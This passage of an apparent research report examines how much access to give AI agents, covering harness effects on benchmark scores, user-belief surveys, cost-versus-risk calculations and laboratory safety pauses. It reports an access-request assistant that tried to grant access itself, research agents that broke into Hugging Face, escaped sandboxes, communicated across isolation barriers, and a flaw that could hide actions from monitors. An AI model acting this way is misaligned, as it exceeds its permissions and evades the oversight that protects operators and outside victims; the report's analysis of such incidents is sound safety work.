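Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to look up, which data to learn from and how long to compute. The essay gives a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool AI, since an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The models that got simple questions wrong when given a single irrelevant tool hadn't learned this. The best models of 2026 come closer, since surplus tools hardly affect them.

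Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took a position between the two. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services, each doing a defined task. The discussion site LessWrong summarises such a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Services could include agents, as long as their tasks had limits. Several of the controls he listed resemble the limits in current products, such as restricting the information a system receives, resetting it to control what it retains, and combining specialists instead of building one system that does everything.

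Drexler agreed that competition would favour giving AI systems control where speed matters, as in missile guidance or financial trading. He argued that it creates little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because those are less urgent and mistakes are more serious. A system that can make an excellent decision can instead offer a person several excellent options. He still thought someone would probably build dangerous agents unless others actively prevented it.

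### How the predictions have fared

Karnofsky's expectation fits products released since 2025 badly, because ChatGPT agent, Codex and Claude Code all execute actions as well as recommend them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the commercial explanation that laboratories make AI agentic because users want it. Karnofsky was right that recommending and executing can be separated, as they are in every product with a planning mode, but many customers use execution when it is available. His idea of dropping particular reviews once they have proved unnecessary has held up better. Developers now do something similar when they let agents read files and edit a project without asking.

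Gwern's economic argument has held up well in software development. Claude Code's move from permission prompts to automated approval is what Amdahl's law would predict. Still, the agents that won customers run with checking models, sandboxes and limited logins, all of which limit an agent without making it wait for a person. Gwern's argument is strongest against limits that use human time and much weaker against a credential that covers one project, which takes no time at each step.

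Customer behaviour also gives Drexler some support. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, and some of Anthropic's customers automate routine coding but still review high-stakes steps themselves. This evidence is limited because it comes from one vendor and Drexler's theory is about far more capable systems. Sorting decisions by speed can also miss dangerous ones. The deletion at PocketOS did serious damage, even though it was a quick, low-level command of the kind Drexler would call tactical.

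Companies may adopt agents because competitors have, or because the seller changed a default, so adoption doesn't prove that agents do more useful work. It does show that a limit requiring constant human effort is unlikely to last unless its users can see what it protects.

### Does doing more of the work preserve understanding?

Some of the human time that a restriction takes up may be useful, because people who do more of a job may understand it better and be better at noticing when an agent is wrong. Gwern describes how people who supervise a capable system can lose the skill to check it, much as drivers who follow satellite navigation stop learning the roads. If that happens to the people who approve an agent's actions, removing restrictions makes the remaining human review less effective over time.

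The Italian results can't settle this. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, but nobody tested whether they understood their code any better, and a few days is too short for much learning.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says researchers should measure what people can do later and without help, including on unfamiliar problems, because a good result with AI may reflect only the AI's ability. They should assign the kind of AI use at random where possible, since people who choose to rely on AI may differ from those who don't. They should also check how participants used it and recruit enough people to detect a realistic effect. The paper's own classroom data show why careful design is needed. Students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it, but the exams also differed in format, timing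 and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

Randomised trials avoid self-selection, but they don't necessarily test restriction. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic trial on coding skills from early 2026, tested the effect of AI assistance, which users of a restricted agent still have. A read-only coding agent can explain an error and write out the whole solution, and a user who pastes it in without reading it learns no more than one whose agent edits the file directly. A trial of restriction would give everyone the same model, let it make changes for only half of them, and test both groups' skills weeks later without AI.

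Until someone runs such a trial, the likely benefit depends on which part of the work the limit leaves to the person. The user of the paste-only email assistant has to find the relevant messages, and probably learns something about the dispute while doing so. If an assistant lacks only a send tool, its user could send a hundred drafts without learning anything about them. An employer that wants staff to keep their understanding would do better to have them choose the approach or explain the result than to have them copy text between windows.

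## Do people who restrict AI tools judge its capability differently?

People who restrict AI tools probably do judge AI's capability differently, but the evidence is indirect. On average, people who use AI heavily, and who use agents as well as chatbots, report larger benefits and more trust. But some people sought or turned down greater access because of what they already thought of AI, and the surveys that link access to beliefs don't show which came first.

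There is reason to expect a difference, because users only observe a model inside a harness, with whatever tools, context and permissions somebody has given it. When the paste-only email assistant can't find last spring's dispute over an invoice, the failure looks the same to the user whether the model is bad at searching or has nothing to search.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test agents. An agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game, and the score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline.

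In September 2026, on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for the model in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

The Standard harness limited Astra's context by letting it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacted long conversations by replacing the older part with a summary.

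| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

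Unlike in the Standard harness, Astra's reasoning setting hardly mattered in the other one, and every run there cost less than the cheapest Standard run. Someone who had seen only the Standard results would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play well and is expensive to run.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%.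 The two settings therefore determined whether Sol looked far worse than a typical person or only somewhat worse.

ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure, because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. If each company supplied its own memory management, the scores would reflect the engineering around the models as well as the models themselves. ARC Prize also believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

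OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the settings in its own products. It has an interest in this because those settings raise its scores, but its customers do use the models that way. The Standard score is more useful to a buyer comparing two companies' models, while the score with OpenAI's settings is more useful to someone deciding what to hand over to Codex. ARC Prize now plans to report both.

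Confusing the two harnesses can also make progress look larger than it was. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The gap of 92.1 points splits into two parts:

- new model, same harness: 62.7 − 7.8 = 54.9 points
- same model, new harness: 99.9 − 62.7 = 37.2 points

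The split would probably differ if the harness were changed first, because OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score by only 25 points on the public games. Either way, much of the apparent jump between models came from the software around them.

### Adding tools

Neither setting gave the model a new tool. The nearest current comparison of a model with and without tools comes from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its makers claim that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in their harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, where the harness offers no tools. The higher score is a vendor's figure for its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. Tools may explain only part of the gap, because a harness also manages the model's context.

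In ARC Prize's own tests, an advanced harness called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize regards these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

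In ComplexMCP's more controlled tests, hiding most of the tools cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by about three-quarters. Someone who had seen only the restricted agent would have had good reason to call it useless.

### Karpathy's claim about two groups of users

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that there was "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports that he complained that many people base their view on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

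Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), contrasts ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbles very easy questions, with the paid version of Codex, which can spend an hour restructuring a whole code base or finding and exploiting security holes. Both descriptions can be true, so people who have used only one of the products may disagree about what AI can do without either side being careless.

Karpathy is at one extreme of the divide. He told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents. His claim is an informed observation, but he did not measure what either group believes.

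Axios describes three camps: power users who run agents around the clock, doubters who think of AI as glitchy chatbots, and resisters who understand AI but want no part of it. The resisters complicate Karpathy's account, because a person may restrict AI systems after judging them to be highly capable. For example, an administrator may deny an agent access to the payroll because the agent would be good at using it.

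Few people have seen the most capable AI products. As a rough indication, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 6%. Only a fraction of those subscribers run coding agents.

### Three causes of different impressions

Karpathy's comparison mixes three differences between the groups.

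| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Older or weaker model | In April 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era | A newer model |
| Missing tools | The paste-only email assistant cannot search the mailbox | A search tool and permission to use it |
| Different tasks | One user asks for a recipe, another for a rewritten program | Trying the same task |

Willison thinks few people realise that voice mode uses an old model, because it feels like the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A user who judges AI by voice mode is about two years out of date, and giving that model more tools would not make it current.

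Experts disagree about how much better paid AI is than free AI. In Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, a CNN report from February 2026, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compares free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. James Landay of Stanford sees no big difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into their free products. But according to the same report, Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, was available only on plans costing $20 a month or more. Someone could therefore have used a nearly up-to-date model for free without ever seeing it act as an agent.

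Karpathy gives two reasons why AI has improved so dramatically at coding. Developers can train models on work that software can check automatically, such as code that either passes or fails its tests. They also concentrate on coding because businesses pay well for it. Landay warns that success at coding doesn't predict success in other professions, many of which lack such checks. People who mostly ask AI for advice may have noticed less improvement because it has improved less at giving advice.

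Of the three causes, only missing tools are a restriction on access. Someone who moves from a free chatbot to a paid coding agent usually changes the model, the tools and the tasks together, so we can't tell which of these changed their mind. The causes also affect each other. For example, people whose assistant can't open files soon stop asking for anything that involves files.

### What surveys have found

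In the survey closest to this question, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked with Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains.

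METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. This may be because they do different work, but METR suspects it is because they know its earlier research on how people overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, people's beliefs about AI depend on what they have read as well as on which tools they use.

The survey measured opinions, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

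Polls of the public show a similar divide over trust. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), the 18% of respondents who used AI several times a day differed from the public as a whole by 20 to 40 points on most questions. In the past week, 58% of them had acted on AI advice without checking it, compared with just over a quarter of all adults. The Network, whose gala sponsors include Anthropic and Microsoft, asked about trust rather than capability, and a person can think an AI system highly capable without trusting it with a tax return.

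Heavier use doesn't always go with a more favourable view. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults. Younger adults used chatbots more, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Some of the pessimists may expect harm because they think AI is powerful, so their answers don't show how capable they believe it is.

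Free access does not always lead to low estimates either. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, reported in March that 49% of the 500 language model users it surveyed thought the models were smarter than themselves. Only 20% of the users had a paid subscription, so even if all the subscribers thought this, another 29% of the sample must have been free users who did too.

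People who use AI regularly may still misunderstand how it works. *How do people think AI works?* (Punya Mishra, 2026) discusses a poll in which only 27% of regular users knew how chatbots produce their answers, while 44% thought chatbots look answers up in a database. Users who believe this may expect chatbots to be more reliable on facts than they are.

### Why sceptics may have less access

If people who restrict AI's access also give low estimates of its capability, the low estimates could have come first. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, 37% of people who didn't use AI gave distrust as their reason. People who distrust AI but have to use it at work might well refuse to connect their mailbox or turn on memory. A survey would then show that restricted users think poorly of AI, even if the restriction hadn't changed their opinion.

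A person's type of work may also affect both how much access they give AI and how capable they judge it to be. A programmer is more likely than a care worker to have tasks that agents do well and an employer that pays for agents. Axios cites an Anthropic report that found experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. They may have learned to use the system better, but people whose work suited it were also more likely to keep using it.

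*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that users were much more likely than non-users to report a good earlier experience with generative AI. Most non-users reported no earlier experience, so they seem to have formed their opinions without trying it. However, only 6.5% of participants were non-users.

### Experiments on how people form these beliefs

Experiments give some reason to think that restricting an AI system could lead people to underestimate it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people tended to overestimate AI agents, but went on to underestimate them if their first experiences exposed weaknesses. A restricted assistant is likely to make a poor first impression, because the user soon asks for something it has no means of doing.

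The impression may spread to other tasks. In an experiment with 240 participants, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried beliefs about an AI system's accuracy from one task to an unrelated one. They also changed those beliefs less than the evidence justified, and delegated more when they thought the system was accurate. A user disappointed by an assistant without tools might therefore give it less work and see fewer of the successes that would correct the mistaken impression.

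People also judge AI by the standards they apply to other people. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) argues that users, especially inexperienced ones, find an AI system's performance so hard to predict that they fall back on what they would expect of a human. A user who reasons this way would conclude that an assistant is incompetent if it can't say what is on tomorrow's calendar, because any human assistant could. That conclusion doesn't follow if the AI system has no access to the calendar.

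None of these experiments varied the tools, so the step from a missing tool to a low estimate of the model remains an inference.

In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had students write research proposals either with AI or only with each other, and questioned them before and afterwards. The students who worked with AI found it more helpful and capable than they had expected, but said it sped them up less than expected. That group had only 19 people, and the analysis did not compare their change in views with the other students'. The result still suggests that "capability" is too broad a word for a questionnaire, since people can find that AI does more than they thought but saves less time than they thought.

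### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People with plenty of access also misjudge AI's capability. The best-known evidence is a METR trial from early 2025, when coding agents were much weaker. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

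The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The developers were still wrong about the direction of the effect after using the tools for the whole study. Outside experts also got the direction wrong, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

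The slowdown finding is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second study using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Study | Estimated change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% slower | 2% to 39% slower |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% faster | 38% faster to 9% slower |
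| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% faster | 15% faster to 9% slower |

METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Many developers refused to join its study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

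The second study therefore lacked the tasks and developers most likely to benefit from AI, which probably made its estimate of the speed-up too small. People who thought highly of AI had avoided the restricted condition, much as sceptics may avoid the unrestricted one. As a result, the study couldn't establish whether the developers' optimism had become accurate as the tools improved.

### Expecting too much of a chat box

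Overestimation doesn't require an agent. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants, who did short tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. The AI was GPT-4o in a chat box on the same page.

In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them with or without AI, as assigned at random.

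| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. The measured time saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it.

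Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt, more than half their total time with AI, and 41% of prompts were just the task instructions, copied and pasted. This set-up is similar to the paste-only email assistant. An assistant that could read the page itself would have spared people the copying, so the missing tool caused some of the delay that participants failed to predict. They overestimated the restricted system because they overlooked the work the restriction left to them.

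Yu and colleagues tested whether experience corrects the mistake by randomly assigning 592 people to complete two tasks with AI, two tasks without it, or a personality questionnaire. All of them then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had just used it chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Working alone was faster on average, but those who had just used AI were less likely to agree that it was.

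This is the most direct evidence that using AI can change what people believe about it, because people were randomly assigned to use it or not. It also suggests that a brief restriction has little effect, since people who worked alone on two tasks then chose AI about as often as those who had filled in the questionnaire.

The studies used an old model and tasks that took under five minutes, and Yu and colleagues measured beliefs within minutes of the experience. Using an agent that often finishes an hour's work for a few weeks might correct the error or make it worse.

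### When a restricted user is right

Someone who uses a restricted AI tool may misjudge the technology even if they are right about how little it helps in their own job. For example, a person with the paste-only email assistant may well be correct that AI saves them no time, given all the copying and pasting. They would be mistaken only if they also said that no AI system could save them time on email.

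These are different claims, and people often use the same words for both:

- what the system does in this job, with its present tools and permissions;
- what the same model would do with more access;
- what the best available model would do with full access.

Daily use gives people good evidence about the first claim and almost none about the others. Someone whose employer has blocked an agent from the customer database can judge how well it answers customers without that access, but they need a trial, or a report from someone who has run one, to judge what it would do with it.

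Users with full access make the reverse mistake when they generalise from their own set-up. A developer whose agent runs all day in a well-organised code base may tell a hospital administrator that AI can do most office work. But the administrator's agent might have no access to patient records and no tests to catch its errors. A low estimate of what AI will do this year could be more accurate for the administrator than the developer's high one.

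However, knowing accurately how well an AI system works under its present limits isn't enough to decide whether to loosen one. If staff report that the read-only email assistant is of little use, their manager might conclude that letting it send mail isn't worth the risk, even though their experience doesn't show how much more useful it would be if it could.

### An experiment that would settle the question

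Researchers could settle most of this by assigning access at random and comparing people's forecasts with measured performance. They could reuse much of the method from Becker and colleagues' trial, in which developers listed their tasks in advance, forecast the result, and only then learned which tasks they could do with AI. But each developer worked both with and without AI, so the trial could not show how a lasting restriction changes a person's beliefs. To test that, researchers would have to assign access by person rather than by task.

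Four groups would separate the effect of the tools from that of the model. Two would get a current model and two an older one, and in each pair one group would have a chat box and the other an agent with tools. Everyone would do the same kind of work for several weeks. They would then estimate how likely two set-ups, the chat box and the full agent, both with the current model, were to complete each of a list of new tasks. The researchers would run both set-ups on those tasks and calculate:

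*error = average forecast − measured success rate*

A negative error means that people underestimated the system. Suppose that the current model completes 30% of the tasks in the chat box and 75% as an agent, and that the two groups who had used it gave these invented forecasts:

| Group | Forecast for chat box | Error (points) | Forecast for agent | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the chat box | 32% | +2 | 45% | −30 |
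| Used the agent | 50% | +20 | 88% | +13 |

These results would mean that restricted users understand their own tool well but badly underestimate the agent, while unrestricted users overrate both. If the two groups instead gave similar forecasts for the agent, restriction would not explain the gap Karpathy described, and the researchers could check whether the groups with the older model gave lower forecasts.

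The number of people needed depends on how much their forecasts vary. A common approximation for the size of each group is:

*n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²*

If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 100 people in each group to detect a difference of 10 points. That is about 400 people in all, compared with 57 in METR's second study.

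Recruitment would be the hardest part. Participants would have to agree to any of the four set-ups before learning which they would get, and the pay would have to be high enough to keep keen users from dropping out. METR has suggested a similar approach for a future survey, in which it would ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI tools for a month and then take the tools away from some of them. In its 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month.

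Some people in the chat-box groups would probably use an agent at home. The researchers should record this but still analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, since dropping those who used one would remove the people keenest on AI. At the end of the study, the researchers could give the chat-box groups a week with the full agent and ask for new forecasts. If the errors disappeared, an employer could correct its staff's view of what AI can do with a short supervised trial and keep the everyday limits.

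## How do laboratories, companies and users decide how much access to give?

Companies and governments mostly advise giving an agent little access at first and adding more once it has a good record. This advice is based on comparing what a permission saves with the harm it does on average. Few organisations know those numbers precisely enough to make the comparison exactly, so they rely on rules that remain useful when the estimates are poor.

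### Comparing the saving with the expected loss

A permission is worth granting if it saves more per task than it loses per task on average:

*saving per task > chance of harm per task × size of the loss*

The product on the right is the *expected loss*. Suppose an agent that pays invoices by itself saves $10 of staff time per task and goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision to give access depends on the size of the loss.

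| Loss when it goes wrong | Expected loss per task | Saving minus expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5 | +$5 | Grant |
| $100,000 | $10 | $0 | Break-even |
| $500,000 | $50 | −$40 | Withhold or require review |

The agent is equally reliable in every row, so knowing how often it fails is not enough to decide.

Review has to pass the same test. If checking a payment takes $2 of someone's time, the permission saves only $8 per task. If a bad payment would lose $500,000, the reviewer would have to catch at least 84% of bad payments to reduce the expected loss per task from $50 to $8. A reviewer who caught 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused planted commands, would reduce it only to about $43.

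The company could instead reduce the possible loss. If the account the agent pays from never holds more than $50,000, the expected loss falls to $5 and the permission is worth granting without review. A delay that lets people cancel a mistaken action, like the one Railway extended after the PocketOS deletion, also reduces the loss.

Official guidance uses the same factors without the calculation. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, makes each organisation responsible for assessing the likelihood and impact of a compromise. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, adds reversibility and advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by all three factors and choose safeguards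 to match.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The chance of harm is usually the hardest number to estimate. If an agent has completed *n* tasks without harm, a common approximation puts the highest plausible failure rate at 3 ÷ *n*. If a permission saves $10 per task and a failure loses $50,000, the permission is worth granting only if the agent fails less than once in 5,000 tasks. The company would need about 15,000 harmless tasks to be confident of that, which takes 150 days at 100 tasks a day. If a failure loses $500,000, the company would need 150,000 tasks, which takes just over four years, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then.

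If nobody attacked an agent while it built up its record, even a long record is little evidence of what an attacker could make it do. Tests can provide some of the missing evidence, but the six agencies warn that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions. Staff who have only used a restricted agent also can't say how much time a less restricted one would save.

The calculation also treats each failure as independent of the others. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the invoice agent, each doing 10 tasks a day, and a failure costs $50,000. On average, the company saves $100,000 a day and loses $50,000. If the failures are independent, it can pay for them out of the savings. But the copies run the same model, so they may share a flaw. If all 1,000 failed on the same day once every 1,000 days, the average loss would be the same, but the company would lose $50 million in one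 day.

Failures can also spread between agents. In one scenario from the six agencies, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all its access and can approve payments without triggering an alert. An estimate of the loss based on the tool alone would be far too low.

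Finally, the organisation that grants a permission may not bear the whole loss from a failure. Suppose that a $500,000 failure costs the company $50,000 and its customers $450,000. A company that counts only its own share calculates an expected loss of $5 per task and grants the permission, although the total expected loss is $50.

By late October 2026, OpenAI had already told more than 100 outside organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US government's guidance for laboratories leaves victims of such activity exposed. Parnes works for a security company, which has an interest in this argument, but the incentive problem exists whoever raises it, because a company will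 grant too much access if other people bear the harm from its mistakes.

### Practices that need no exact numbers

An organisation that can't estimate the chance of harm can still reduce the size of the loss, and most of the recommended practices do this.

**Read-only by default.** In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says he would let an agent that sorts support tickets read the whole queue but change only a ticket's routing and labels. The worst mistake it could then make is sending a ticket to the wrong team. He would let an agent that works on a company's servers write a change and run a trial plan, but applying the change would require the same review as one written by a person.

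Thakker proposes giving every agent its own identity. An agent doing a task for one person would also carry that person's identity, and could do only what both of them are allowed to do. If it used the person's login instead, it could access everything that person can, and nobody could tell its actions from theirs in the logs. Microsoft makes a similar recommendation and adds that each agent should have a named human owner and a written purpose. When several agents share a password, a company that wants to stop one of them has to cut off the rest or leave the access open while it separates their access.

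Microsoft advises giving an agent a permanent identity and granting it extra permissions only temporarily. The agent works with minimal permissions, receives more for a particular step, and loses the extra ones when the step is complete. They have to expire automatically, because people seldom go back to remove them.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* shows how narrow a grant of access can be. Its author was testing an assistant that files requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The article illustrates its remedy with an invented employee, Emily, who needs to view a dashboard. The assistant shows her the exact request, and she confirms it. The system then records the assistant, her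 account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The grant works once and expires if unused. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

Thakker points out that a short-lived token offers little protection if the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones indefinitely.

**Review of irreversible steps.** Microsoft would require extra approval before an agent deletes or exports data or changes anyone's privileges. The six agencies list system resets, the deletion of critical records and sending data out of the network as actions that need approval. They also say designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An agent that made this decision could choose a harmful action and then wrongly class it as safe.

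The six agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, increasing access in phases, and evaluating agents continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw access. Microsoft would require new approval whenever an agent's work changes materially. An agent's record of summarising invoices is poor evidence of how it will behave when it pays them.

Some companies want software to withdraw access automatically. Microsoft's Guardian Agents monitor other agents and restrict their access when they detect risky behaviour (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions*). Microsoft both writes the guidance and sells these products.

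The most recent official guidance is consistent with most of these points. On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles include keeping access minimal, temporary and revocable, and involving humans as the stakes rise. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, so a company may not be able to buy software that follows all ten.

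This agreement reflects expert judgement more than measurement. Neither Microsoft nor the six agencies give figures for how many incidents the practices prevent or how much work they require. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and putting containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. A company that followed this advice strictly would probably refuse the invoice permission even with a $50,000 loss, and give up $5 per task. That caution makes more sense for the defence and infrastructure organisations that the guidance addresses, where a failure can harm many outsiders, than for a small business that uses an agent to sort its newsletters.

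### Pauses and staged access at the laboratories

Laboratories also have to decide how much access to give their own unreleased models, and they have less information to go on. A model still in training has no record of use, and a more capable model may find ways out of a sandbox that held the previous one.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold for longer. The company says in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that it "incurred great cost". Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, an estimate that excludes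 the engineers' time and the delay to training.

OpenAI later said it would respond appropriately if going ahead posed "an unacceptable safety risk". That response may mean slowing or stopping the development or release of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI itself judges which risks are unacceptable, and it also bears the cost of stopping.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across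 barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but barred internet access during the training of these models. It announced this on 23 October. It kept the activity but withdrew the permission that had allowed the incident, much as a company might keep its email assistant but remove the send tool.

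There is some reason to doubt the repairs. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

Laboratories also restrict what customers can do with a finished model. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. This approach widens access after a record of use, but for people instead of tasks. On 31 August, Anthropic said that over the summer it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outside parties.

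In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for laboratories that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to give an agent only the access its task needs, connect it only to approved network addresses, and limit communication between agents. It also advises them to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The true probability is unknown, but planning for a high one means that a sandbox has to hold even when an agent is trying to escape.

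*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, explains that under these practices a laboratory should assess the risks before each training run and start or resume the run only when its leaders are satisfied. The laboratory should also define and score near-misses, in which an agent could easily have broken its limits but didn't. Because failures are rare, counting near-misses should provide evidence faster than waiting for harm. But the practices are voluntary, and the leaders who must be satisfied work for the company that wants the run to continue.

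### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Individual users can rarely design their own permissions, so they depend on the settings a product offers. The clearest example of a restricted setting is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which removes tools. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it was for a small number of security-conscious people, such as executives at prominent organisations, and most users didn't need it. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June, still as an option.

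The help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes.

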